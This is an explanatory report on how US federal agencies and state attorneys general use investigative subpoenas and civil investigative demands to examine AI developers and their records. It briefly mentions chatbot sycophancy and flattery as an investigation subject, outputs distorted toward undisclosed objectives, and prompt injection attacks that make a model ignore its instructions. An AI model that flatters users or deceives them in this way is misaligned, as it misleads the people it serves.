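# Investigative Subpoenas and the Oversight of Deployed Machine Learning Systems in the United States

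## What is an investigative subpoena, and what can it reach in a machine learning system?

An investigative subpoena is a demand for records, written answers or testimony that an enforcement agency issues, before any lawsuit, to find out whether someone has broken the law. These subpoenas come from state attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers, and from federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress granted the federal powers one statute at a time, and in a 2002 report to Congress the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 335 of them. The general term for such demands is compulsory process, meaning that a court can enforce them. In consumer protection cases, the FTC and many states use a form called the civil investigative demand (CID), which the FTC describes to businesses as "a kind of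 subpoena".

Since 2023 enforcers have used these powers on companies that build machine learning systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc* (LexBlog, 2023) reports that the FTC sent a CID that year to OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general served the company with a separate subpoena. Neither demand required a statute about AI. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists advertising, health data, deep learning models and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, among the state subpoena's subjects.

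### Warrants, lawsuits, audits and inspections

An agency can issue an investigative subpoena without a judge's approval and without probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for expecting a search to turn up evidence of a crime. A search warrant, which lets officers enter a place and take what they find there, requires both. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Company v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court reasoned that an agency uses a subpoena to gather the facts on which it might later bring a charge, so it cannot be required to prove the charge first. If the recipient resists, a court reviews the demand leniently. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* sets out the usual test: the agency must have authority over the matter, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

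A subpoena lets an agency start an investigation easily, but the recipient does the searching. A company that receives a subpoena for its safety tests looks through its own systems and hands over what it finds, so the agency depends on the company's diligence in a way that officers with a warrant do not.

In a lawsuit, the complaint defines the dispute, and each side can demand evidence from the other through discovery. An investigative subpoena comes before a lawsuit that may never be filed, and only the government can make demands. It can also go to companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. The FTC sends some civil investigative demands (CIDs) to third parties that hold useful information, which in an AI investigation might include a cloud provider or a firm that built its product on someone else's model.

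In an audit, an outside examiner checks a system against a standard and gives an opinion, without needing to suspect wrongdoing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that AI companies had agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. A company that hires its own auditor has some say over what the auditor sees, whereas the recipient of a subpoena can negotiate its scope but does not set it.

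Licensing inspections apply in industries where a firm needs permission to operate. The regulator can inspect before anything has gone wrong and can withhold permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would create such a regime for advanced AI models by requiring approval before release. An agency that has only subpoenas usually investigates after the product is on the market and has no approval to withhold.

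### The course of an investigation

The FTC's consumer protection cases are a convenient example because the agency explains the procedure to recipients in plain language. Other enforcers follow a broadly similar procedure with different deadlines.

An investigation needs a trigger, such as a run of complaints, a news story or an accident. In September 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 2 October the office had served a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

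An enforcer may begin with a preservation demand, a letter telling the company to keep records that the investigation may need. Even without such a letter, a company that receives a CID must stop any routine deletion that could destroy relevant material, including material it considers privileged. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Tips For Managing the Response to an FTC Civil Investigative Demand* lists an internal preservation notice as the first step, since a dispute over destroyed evidence is a bad start for a company that hopes to have the case closed. For an AI company, the duty matters most for stored user conversations, which it might otherwise delete on a schedule.

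The demand describes the conduct under investigation and cites the laws the company may have broken. It can be long. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI was 20 pages, and CIO Dive counted 49 multipart requests in it, on subjects ranging from training data sources to organisational charts.

Negotiation over scope begins soon after the subpoena arrives. The FTC requires a "meet and confer" within 14 days of receipt, and the company must bring someone who understands how it keeps its records. The two sides discuss deadlines, file formats and claims of attorney-client privilege, and FTC staff may agree to reframe a request that would be too burdensome to answer. The records expert is important when the request concerns a machine learning system. For example, it is hard to settle the scope of a request for every conversation in which a chatbot discussed self-harm without knowing how the company indexes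 conversations and how long it keeps them.

A company that still objects can file a petition to quash, which asks the agency to cancel or narrow the demand. At the FTC, it must file within 20 days of service, must already have raised its concerns at the meeting, and must answer the uncontested parts on time. The full Commission decides the petition, according to the FTC's current summary of its powers (2025). Both the petition and the decision are public. Since the investigation is otherwise confidential, a company that wants to avoid publicity has a reason to agree on the scope without filing a petition.

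The company then produces its documents, answers questions in writing and, if the agency requires it, sends people to testify under oath. FTC staff review the material and may close the case. If they favour enforcement, they usually send the company a draft complaint and a proposed settlement, and negotiate before litigating, as *Practical Tips for When Your Company Gets an FTC CID* explains. A settlement takes the form of a consent order, which binds the company without an admission of liability. If the talks fail, the Commission can issue a complaint or go to court, provided it has "reason to believe" that someone has violated the law.

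Most of these investigations are not public. LexBlog called it fairly rare for an FTC consumer protection investigation to leak, as the OpenAI investigation did, so the public probably knows about only some of the investigations of AI companies.

### Why refusal brings no immediate penalty

Most investigative subpoenas are not self-executing, meaning the agency that issues one cannot punish a recipient who ignores it. The Justice Department's 2002 survey found that all federal administrative subpoenas were enforced through the courts. The agency, or in some cases the Justice Department on its behalf, asks a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The court typically orders the recipient to explain why it should not have to comply. If the explanation fails, the court orders compliance, and only a recipient who defies that order faces penalties for contempt.

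Because these proceedings are short and the recipient bears a heavy burden, a company that refuses a valid demand mostly gains time, which can be valuable when the product changes every few months. Courts have nonetheless defended the division of labour between agency and judge as "an inherent protection against abuse of subpoena power".

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act creates a partial exception. It lets the Commission order a company to file a special report, even when the Commission suspects no violation. If the company still has not filed thirty days after receiving a notice of default, it becomes liable for a penalty for each further day. The Commission does not need to win a court order compelling the report first, but it still has to sue to collect the penalty.

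Some agencies can also pressure companies to comply without going to court. The Justice Department cited the Federal Maritime Commission, which could suspend the tariffs of a shipping line that withheld information and ask the Treasury to refuse clearance to its ships. No statute gives a consumer protection agency comparable power over an AI developer.

State demands work in much the same way, and state attorneys general have argued that a subpoena therefore does not legally injure its recipient until a court orders compliance. The Supreme Court disagreed in April 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, at least for a recipient who claimed that the demand threatened its First Amendment rights. The law firm Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* reviews the states' arguments. Under the decision, such a recipient can go to federal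 court before any court has ordered it to comply. The decision does not settle whether a given subpoena is valid, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* stresses, and it does not make state subpoenas self-executing.

### What a deployed system leaves behind

A chatbot in public use consists of a trained model and a good deal of software and text around it, and the company that runs it accumulates records about all of these. Some of the records are ordinary documents like those lawyers have always exchanged, while others are files that nobody can usefully read from beginning to end.

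| Item | What it can show | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and saved versions | How the model behaves when a tester runs it, and what changed between versions | Very large files of numbers |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Whether the company used personal or unlawfully obtained material, and what behaviour it trained for | Very large datasets; source lists and data contracts are ordinary documents |
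| System prompts and settings | What the company instructed the model to do, and which safeguards were on | Short texts and configuration files |
| Safety test results | Which risks the company had measured, and when | Mostly reports and spreadsheets, with raw test data behind them |
| Conversation and action logs | What users and the system did, how often, and whether a filter flagged it | Databases that staff must query |
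| Incident reports | When the company learned of a failure and how it responded | Ordinary documents |
| Staff messages | What employees knew about a problem, and who decided to ship anyway | Emails and chats, which are ordinary documents |

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Developers save copies along the way, and after training the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. No line in a weights file contains a rule such as "agree with the user", so an investigator who obtained the file would have to run the model, or examine its inner workings with specialist tools, to learn how it behaves.

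Even the right weights may not be enough to reproduce a harmful reply. The reply also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation), any filters, what the user had typed earlier, and a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Someone investigating a reply from March needs all of these as they were in March, and even then may have to run the model many times. This is one reason to ask early for the routine items in the table, such as old configuration files.

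Chatbot developers usually train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and human ratings that reward the behaviour they want. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI how it obtained, vetted and filtered its data, and how it used fine-tuning, retraining and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high scores. A company can answer such questions in writing, without handing over the data. In a case about conduct, the fine-tuning data is often more revealing than the initial text, because it is small enough to sample and records the company's choices about how its product should behave.

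Logs are stored records of a deployed system's inputs, outputs, actions and safety flags. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as running code or sending messages, the actions may matter more than the words. Logs are the most direct evidence of what happened to a particular person on a particular day. They also let an investigator count similar incidents, which helps distinguish a pattern from an isolated case. However, logs can be lost or deleted, and they contain a lot of other people's private information. When the FTC sent 6(b) orders to makers of companion chatbots in 2025, it asked how they collect, retain and delete user information, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. It also asked how they test for negative effects after release.

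A demand for documents reaches only documents that exist. If a company never tested its chatbot for sycophancy, it has no results to produce, though their absence may be useful evidence. A civil investigative demand (CID) can also require written reports and answers, so an enforcer can ask the company to run a count on its logs or explain a setting that no memo described.

### Why enforcers rely on consumer protection law

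As of December 2026, no federal statute gives a regulator standing access to general-purpose AI models. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals in Congress, including the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but none has passed. The arrangement between the White House and the leading developers rests on commitments that the parties called "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's report *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials may obtain a good deal of access that way, but they could not enforce a moral commitment in court.

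Enforcers therefore work with statutes that cover nearly every business. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts in commerce, and most states have a similar law. A practice is deceptive if a material statement or omission in it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. When the FTC announced a ten-year authorisation for compulsory process in AI investigations, it said that fraud, deception and privacy infringements committed with AI may violate the Act. Forty-two attorneys general warned in a letter, described by Kelley Drye, that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws.

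The choice of statute shapes what an investigator can sensibly ask for. Neither definition mentions a model's capabilities or how well its developer controls it. These become relevant when they relate to a claim the company made or an injury to consumers. If a company advertises a chatbot as suitable for teenagers, its internal tests on simulated teenage users are relevant to whether the advertisement was true. If users were harmed, logs and staff messages can help establish how many, and whether they could have avoided it. An enforcer has a much weaker basis for acting on a dangerous capability if the company never misdescribed it and it has not injured consumers and is not likely to.

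## What can federal agencies demand from an AI company?

Most of what the public knows about federal demands on AI developers concerns the FTC, which relies mainly on two legal tools. To investigate a company for unfair or deceptive conduct, it must send a civil investigative demand (CID), as it did to OpenAI in 2023. To study an industry, it can send 6(b) orders to companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing, as it did to seven chatbot companies in September 2025.

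### How the FTC authorises a CID

Section 20 of the FTC Act authorizes the Commission to issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) when it has "reason to believe" that a person may hold documents, things or information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. It does not need to believe, or have evidence, that the recipient did anything wrong. Senator Ted Cruz blurred this point in a letter to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published after the OpenAI demand leaked. Cruz stated the standard accurately, then asked whether, before sending the demand, the FTC had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law.

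Before staff can send a CID, the Commission must adopt a resolution authorising compulsory process, and a Commissioner must then sign the demand. The Commission cannot delegate the signature to staff. The National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains that until late 2023, staff who wanted to investigate an AI product typically had to seek a resolution for that investigation. In November 2023, the Commissioners voted 3-0 for an omnibus resolution, which covers a whole subject instead of a single investigation. It applies to products and services that use AI, and to those that sellers claim were made with AI or can detect it. The FTC described AI as including machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of objectives, so a credit-scoring program would probably count as well as a chatbot.

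The resolution lasts ten years, until November 2033. It removes the need for a new vote of the full Commission for each AI investigation, but it did not change what a CID may contain or what conduct is unlawful. It does leave recipients less informed, because the FTC's rules treat a copy of the resolution as sufficient notice of an investigation's purpose, and a company learns little from a resolution this broad. The company's main protection is a separate requirement in Section 20 that every CID state the nature of the suspected conduct and the applicable law.

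### What a CID can require

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand to require documents, "tangible things", written reports or answers, and oral testimony, in any combination. The demand must describe each class of material definitely enough for the company to identify it, and allow a reasonable time to assemble it. The agency's *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, count electronically stored information as documents, including chat logs, test databases and staff messages. FTC staff can also specify the file format. Otherwise, the company must produce the files as it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form.

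Because the company does its own searching, Congress requires sworn responses. Someone who knows how the company responded must swear that it has handed over everything in its possession, custody or control that the demand covers, though this oath doesn't guarantee that the search was thorough. The company must also answer each written question separately, fully and under oath, or give its reasons for objecting.

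The FTC can question an individual employee or require testimony from the company itself. When it requires testimony from the company, it lists the topics and the company chooses who will speak. Those witnesses must testify to what is "known or reasonably available" to the company, and their answers bind it. A witness sent to discuss a chatbot's safeguards therefore cannot claim not to know why the company switched off a filter if a colleague knows the reason. The hearing is private, and a lawyer may advise the witness and object on grounds of privilege or another legal right, but may not otherwise interrupt.

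Since the FTC revised its procedures in 2012, a company must talk to staff before it petitions to quash a demand (*Rules of Practice*, Federal Register, 2012). The FTC reports that staff routinely narrow or defer requests. If the talks fail, the company can petition the Commission in at most 5,000 words. Staff can reply to the Commission without sending the company a copy. The Commission rules within 40 days of the filing, and the deadline for complying with the challenged parts of the demand is suspended until then. With the 20 days allowed for filing, a company can delay the disputed parts for about two months before anyone goes to court.

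If the company still refuses, the FTC's General Counsel can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the company can appeal a final order. Section 20 also lets the FTC serve a CID abroad. The federal court in Washington can enforce it as far as constitutional limits on jurisdiction allow. This could matter for foreign developers that offer chatbots to Americans.

A custodian controls the material the FTC receives, and outsiders generally cannot see it without the company's consent. Under Section 21 of the FTC Act, the agency does not have to release the material in response to public records requests. The FTC can use it in its own cases. It can also share it with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for official purposes, so the records could support a state investigation. Congress can obtain the material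 too, but if the company marked it confidential, the FTC must immediately notify the company.

A company's duty to preserve records for an investigation, including user conversations, ends if twelve months pass after the staff's last written communication and the company has not been told that the investigation is over. The company can then lawfully delete evidence even if the investigation is still open.

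### Does "tangible things" cover model weights?

Neither Section 20 nor the FTC's rules mentions model weights, so whether the agency can demand them depends on how broadly the general terms are read. Congress added "tangible things" to Section 20 in 1994 but did not define the phrase. In ordinary usage it suggests a physical object such as a faulty appliance, not a file of numbers. The FTC's rules, however, refer to "tangible things, including electronic media". On that reading, the agency could demand a drive on which the company had stored the weights.

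The FTC has a more natural argument that weights are documents. Its rules define electronically stored information to include data compilations in any electronic medium from which someone can obtain information, if necessary after the company translates them into a usable form. A weights file appears to fit this definition. The rules also let the FTC require material for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling", and an investigator would want to test a model. A company could answer that the rules go further than the statute, because Section 20 defines documentary material with a list of items such as books, reports, memoranda and charts, and a large model is more a working product than a record of anything. Courts do not appear to have decided the question. The FTC probably has the stronger argument because the list ends in "or other document", which leaves room for new formats, but a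 company with valuable weights would have good reason to contest it.

Whether weights are classed as documents or tangible things also affects what happens to them after the company submits them. The FTC's custodian can copy documents and send the copies to other federal law enforcement agencies. Section 21 provides only for making tangible things available to FTC staff or for inspection by other agencies. When a case ends, the company can ask for its material back, but the FTC need not return copies it made of documents. A developer worried about theft might therefore prefer to submit a drive as a tangible thing, even though that concedes that the term covers it.

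The FTC can also issue an access order, which requires a company under investigation to open its files, including electronic media, for examination and copying. But the FTC's rules do not allow access orders in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices, so these orders would be useful against an AI developer mainly in a competition case.

### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The leaked CID shows that an enforcer can ask a lot about a model without demanding the model itself. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security or to "risks of harm to consumers", including damage to people's reputations, which a chatbot can cause by generating false statements about them. The FTC also wanted to determine whether seeking monetary relief would be in the public interest.

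The FTC's questions to OpenAI about its models began with training data. K-12 Dive reported that the agency wanted details of the data behind each large language model since mid-2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. The FTC also asked who took part in training and what role human feedback played. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's list of the requests includes questions about how OpenAI assessed risk before releasing a new model and how it kept personal information out of the training data.

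Other questions concerned the product after release. The FTC asked whether OpenAI had tested its models' capacity to make false or disparaging statements about real people, and what complaints it had received. It asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment information to other users. It also asked about all actual or attempted prompt injection attacks, in which someone plants text that causes a model to ignore its instructions. A complete list of attempts would be hard to provide, because an attempt can look much like an ordinary message and go unrecognised by the company and its software.

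Frankfurt Kurnit was most struck by the FTC's requests about advertising. The agency asked OpenAI for every advertisement or public statement about its products' capabilities and accuracy, and for any research into what consumers understood about them. The FTC could compare this material with OpenAI's internal tests.

News of the investigation broke hours after a hearing at which House Republicans accused Khan of being too aggressive towards technology companies (Fortune, 2023). Two months later, Cruz objected more fully in a letter, arguing that the FTC had traditionally acted on harm from a product's use rather than its design, and that it would be policing speech if it examined training data for bias or misinformation. He also asked how OpenAI's filtering of inputs and outputs related to any violation of the FTC Act.

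This objection depends on whether asking about a design amounts to regulating it. Design records can be relevant to ordinary claims, such as a claim that a company dishonestly advertised its chatbot as accurate. Cruz had a stronger argument about what might follow. An order telling OpenAI which outputs to filter would go much further than a question about its filters, and he was entitled to ask whether the FTC was considering one.

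The FTC's demand to OpenAI has led to no publicly known lawsuit or settlement. In 2023, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* suggested that the outcome could set new consumer protection guardrails for generative AI. In August 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) surveyed the agency's recent AI cases and listed none against OpenAI. The investigation may have stalled because, as the survey describes, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC in July 2025 to review investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC does not discuss the status of its investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether that review ended this one. *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (Wayne, 2025) requested the agency's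 file on OpenAI in March 2025, but a public records request is unlikely to help much because Section 21 allows the FTC to withhold whatever the company produced under compulsion.

Design records remain relevant under the agency's narrower approach since then. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may deceive consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. As DiResta explains, a wrong answer is not a violation in itself, but it may point to one if it results from a design decision that runs against what users reasonably expect. To prove such a case, the FTC would need to learn what the company had trained the model to do, a subject the 2023 demand also covered. The same need arose in a smaller, settled case against Workado, which sold an AI-text detector. Workado had advertised that it developed the tool with a broad range of material,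 but according to the FTC, it had trained or fine-tuned the model mainly on academic writing.

OpenAI is among the companies in a newer FTC investigation into AI risks, according to the headline of CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

### Suing without waiting for the answers

A company may delay its response to a CID in the hope that the agency will lose interest or find the evidence out of date. In a June 2026 interview, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson tried to discourage this (Vasant 2026, *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*). He complained of companies that "trickle stuff along" to complicate enforcement, and noted that going to court over a CID is itself expensive. He said he will enforce the CID if he lacks the evidence for a complaint, but will otherwise sue over the underlying conduct: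 "I don't care if you haven't responded to the CID". He also said he was more likely to negotiate with companies that had been honest in their disclosures.

Ferguson cited the FTC's case against Amazon over "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they did not intend to make. In May 2025 the FTC asked a federal judge to sanction Amazon for wrongly claiming that incriminating documents were privileged. The FTC won sanctions, including 90 days to gather evidence about the documents and an order barring Amazon from using them to its advantage.

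He was speaking about FTC investigations generally, and his threat would carry more weight in some AI cases than in others. An agency can build much of a deception case from outside the company by comparing advertisements with what the product does when agency staff use it. It would be harder to show from outside how many users a chatbot had harmed or when the developer learned of the problem, because most of that evidence is in logs and staff messages. Even in those cases, delay has a drawback for the company, because once the FTC sues, it can demand the same records through discovery, with a judge already in charge of the case.

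### Special reports under Section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order a business to file annual or special reports, or written answers to specific questions, about its organisation, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. The Commission sets the deadline and can require answers under oath. Banks, federal credit unions and common carriers are largely exempt. The Commission cannot use Section 6(b) to compel oral testimony. The section also does not mention tangible things, so Section 20 is a better basis for demanding model weights.

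The FTC describes Section 6(b) of the FTC Act as a way to conduct wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. It can also use special reports to check on companies already under court decrees, a use the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A company can petition to quash a 6(b) order, as it can a civil investigative demand.

The FTC can require special reports without suspecting wrongdoing, but its rules do not allow it to require them in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices, where CIDs are the only permitted form of compulsory process. If a study found signs that a chatbot company had deceived parents, staff would need a CID to compel more information from that company for an investigation. The FTC could still use the answers it already had, because its confidentiality rules do not prevent it from disclosing relevant information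 in a case to which it is a party. A company therefore has reason to answer a study as carefully as it would an investigation.

The FTC faces tighter limits on publishing information than on collecting it. It can publish what it learns when that serves the public interest, as it did in a 2016 report on companies that buy patents to assert them against others. It cannot publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and its findings must not reveal them indirectly. If the FTC concludes that a document marked confidential does not deserve that protection, it must give the company at least ten days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to stop the release. The public may therefore learn a good deal about an industry from a study but little about any one company's model.

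The FTC first used this power on leading AI developers to examine competition. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It requested the agreements and the reasons behind them, and asked how the partnerships affected decisions on new products, oversight rights and access to the resources needed for generative AI. The questions concerned the business relationships far more than the behaviour of any model.

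### The 2025 orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to question seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC said that users, particularly young ones, may come to trust chatbots that communicate like a friend. It defined a companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering advice or entertainment, so the definition included general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as artificial friends.

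The FTC's template *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered requests, most with many parts. Each company had 45 days to file a report sworn by an official who had prepared it or supervised its preparation. Most questions covered the period since January 2022. If a company could not answer a question, it had 14 days to say so and to name whoever held the information. When a company has built its chatbot on another firm's model, staff can use that answer to learn whom to ask next.

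The FTC asked which model each product used, who had developed it and, if the company had developed it itself, what data it had used. The companies had to describe how they trained and fine-tuned their systems and how they tested them, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The FTC also asked for the system prompts, filters and other data that shaped the 25 characters most popular with each age group. Companies had to explain why they had rejected any safeguard they considered before release. None of the 23 requests was for a copy of the model weights.

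To answer the questions about testing, the company had to state the product version for each assessment of harm, the measures and thresholds it had applied, and the job title of the person who approved the release. Staff could use such answers to see whether a company had missed a problem, or had measured it and released the product anyway.

The FTC asked how companies detected harm after release, whether through automated classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. For each output a company had linked to a harm, the FTC requested the date, the user's age group, and any sanction or safeguard that followed. It also asked for monthly counts of complaints and statistics on how often chatbots produced sexually themed replies to minors. The companies' engineers would have had to query databases for most of this.

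The FTC asked companies how they keep and delete user data, who could see it, and how they logged that access. It requested de-identified complaints and samples of outputs, but not users' conversations in bulk. This protects users' privacy somewhat, but FTC staff must rely on each company's judgement about which conversations involved harm.

The wording of the requests also makes the FTC depend on the company. In most places the FTC asked for documents "sufficient to show" something, which lets a company choose a few that answer the question. But it asked for all documents on concerns that employees and contractors raised about harms, safeguards or personal data. This difference is sensible because a company can fairly summarise its testing procedure but has an obvious interest in leaving out an email in which an engineer objected to a launch.

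As of early December 2026, more than a year after the answers were due, no findings from the study appear to be public. The FTC has no deadline for publishing them, and a company that has filed a complete report may hear nothing further.

### Other federal agencies

Several agencies have comparable powers within their own fields. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending and payments, can issue CIDs under a statute worded nearly the same as the FTC's. That statute, 12 U.S.C. § 5562, covers documents, tangible things and information, and the CFPB could use it to investigate a lender's credit model. The Justice Department can issue CIDs in antitrust investigations under a separate statute dating from 1962. In August 2024 the department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords had used its rent-setting software to align their prices.

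The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) usually investigates after someone files a charge of discrimination, and it can demand evidence relevant to that charge. In 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, alleging that the company had programmed its recruitment software to reject older applicants automatically. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can issue subpoenas over what companies tell investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require continuing reports from carmakers. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems to report certain crashes, so it can learn of them without waiting for complaints.

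Apart from NHTSA, these agencies mostly encounter an automated system through the business that uses it, such as a lender, landlord or employer, which may know little about how the system works. The CFPB can also send CIDs to "any person" who may have relevant information, so it could question even a developer that has never dealt with a borrower.

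## What can state attorneys general demand, and can they impound a model?

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws that resemble the FTC Act, but each state's legislature wrote its own investigative powers. In some states, including Illinois, New Jersey and Texas, the attorney general can, with a court's permission, impound evidence and hold it until the case ends. Legislators wrote these provisions with account books and samples of goods in mind, so the wording fits a trained model awkwardly.

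### Four powers in one section

Section 3 of the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act (Illinois General Assembly, *815 ILCS 505/3*) lists the main powers in one place. The attorney general can use them when a business appears to have broken the Act or to be about to break it, when a consumer complains in writing, or when an investigation seems to be in the public interest. The attorney general may then require a sworn report, examine people under oath, and examine merchandise, samples and records. With an order from a Circuit Court, the state's trial court, the attorney general may also impound a record or a "sample of merchandise" and keep it until the proceedings end.

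The attorney general can require a sworn report covering "all information as he may consider necessary" and set its terms. The office could order a chatbot maker to report how many conversations its self-harm filter flagged each month, specifying the dates and counting method. The company would then have committed to a figure under oath before any lawsuit began.

The power to examine "any person" covers executives, former engineers, and contractors who rated the model's replies. But many AI developers are in California, and an Illinois official would usually need a California court's help to compel a witness who lives there.

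New Jersey's section 56:8-3, whose wording Counsel Stack traces to a 1960 law, is nearly the same as the Illinois provision. However, Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) shows that it ties testimony to "the sale or advertisement of any merchandise", while Illinois refers to any trade or commerce. A developer might therefore object to questions about a research model it never released. The objection would be weaker against a demand for a sworn report, because the attorney general may require the report to include any "other data and information" considered necessary. A neighbouring section in the same edition adds the power to issue subpoenas and hold hearings.

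A version of the bill held by the New Jersey State Library would have let the attorney general "impound" records and samples. Legislators struck out that word and added a requirement for a Superior Court order. As a result, a New Jersey judge would have to approve any attempt to hold a model, and could attach conditions.

Texas divides these powers between two sections of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Section 17.60, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, covers sworn reports, testimony and merchandise, and allows the state to impound only samples of merchandise. Section 17.61 covers documents, which a company must produce for inspection and copying, normally at its own office, when the state serves a civil investigative demand (CID). The state may demand only documents it could obtain through discovery in a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot see them without the company's consent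 or a court order, and the state needs a judge's approval before it presents trade secrets in court.

Texas can serve a CID outside the state on a person who "has engaged in conduct in violation" of the Act, but the purpose of a CID is to find out whether someone has. A developer could argue that Texas must therefore prove a violation before it can serve a CID out of state. A court would probably require no more than a plausible allegation, since the literal reading would make the power almost useless against out-of-state companies.

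### What happens if a company refuses

As with federal demands, the state must go to court to compel a company to comply. In Texas, the company can ask a district court to narrow or cancel a CID within 20 days or before the response is due, whichever comes first. If it defies a final enforcement order, it can face contempt. Texas also makes it a misdemeanour to hide, alter or destroy material with intent to evade a demand, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both. An employee who deleted chat logs to keep them from investigators could therefore commit a crime, but routine deletion without that intent would not be an offence under this provision.

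Illinois gives its courts a more drastic remedy. Under section 6 of its Act (815 ILCS 505/6), if a company refuses to file a report or obey a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to stop it from selling or advertising its merchandise or conducting the trade involved. The court can also suspend an out-of-state company's authority to do business in Illinois. A chatbot maker could in principle lose its Illinois market for refusing to answer questions, before anyone had shown that the chatbot broke the law. A judge would probably reserve these sanctions for outright defiance and settle an ordinary dispute over scope by ordering the company to answer. A recipient with a First Amendment objection may be able to go to federal court first, as the Supreme Court held in *First Choice*.

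### California and New York

California and New York, whose attorneys general have both investigated chatbot companies, rely on general investigative statutes with no impoundment clause.

California gives investigative powers to the head of each state department, including the attorney general, for subjects within the department's jurisdiction. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* lists subpoenas for testimony, documents, "tangible things" and any "writing" as the state's Evidence Code defines it. That definition includes symbols recorded by any means and however stored, so it would cover a file of numbers more clearly than the older wording in Illinois does. The department head can also send written questions, and inspect and copy records.

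If a recipient refuses, the department head petitions a superior court for an order under *Government Code section 11187* (Public.Law). In a case reported in *56 Cal.2d 524* (SCOCAL), a trial court fined the company Rocklite $500 for contempt of such an order and ordered its officers jailed until the company produced the documents. That fine would be negligible to a large AI developer, but the prospect of jail might concern its executives.

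New York's Executive Law 63(12), in Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025), covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and persistent fraud or illegality in business. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, restitution and damages, and can issue subpoenas and "take proof" in connection with such a case. The statute counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a misleading statement to a chatbot's many users would easily qualify. It defines fraud to include deception, concealment and false promises. A New York court held, in a decision published on Leagle, that subpoenas sent after complaints about magazine renewal notices fell within the attorney general's "broad authority".

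The attorney general can also issue subpoenas under 63(12) after filing a lawsuit, and so need not rely on discovery alone. Subdivision 8 of the same statute makes it a misdemeanour to disobey a subpoena without reasonable cause, so a recipient can be punished without first disobeying a court order. However, the attorney general needs the governor's approval for an inquiry under that subdivision.

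### Is a model a record or a sample of merchandise?

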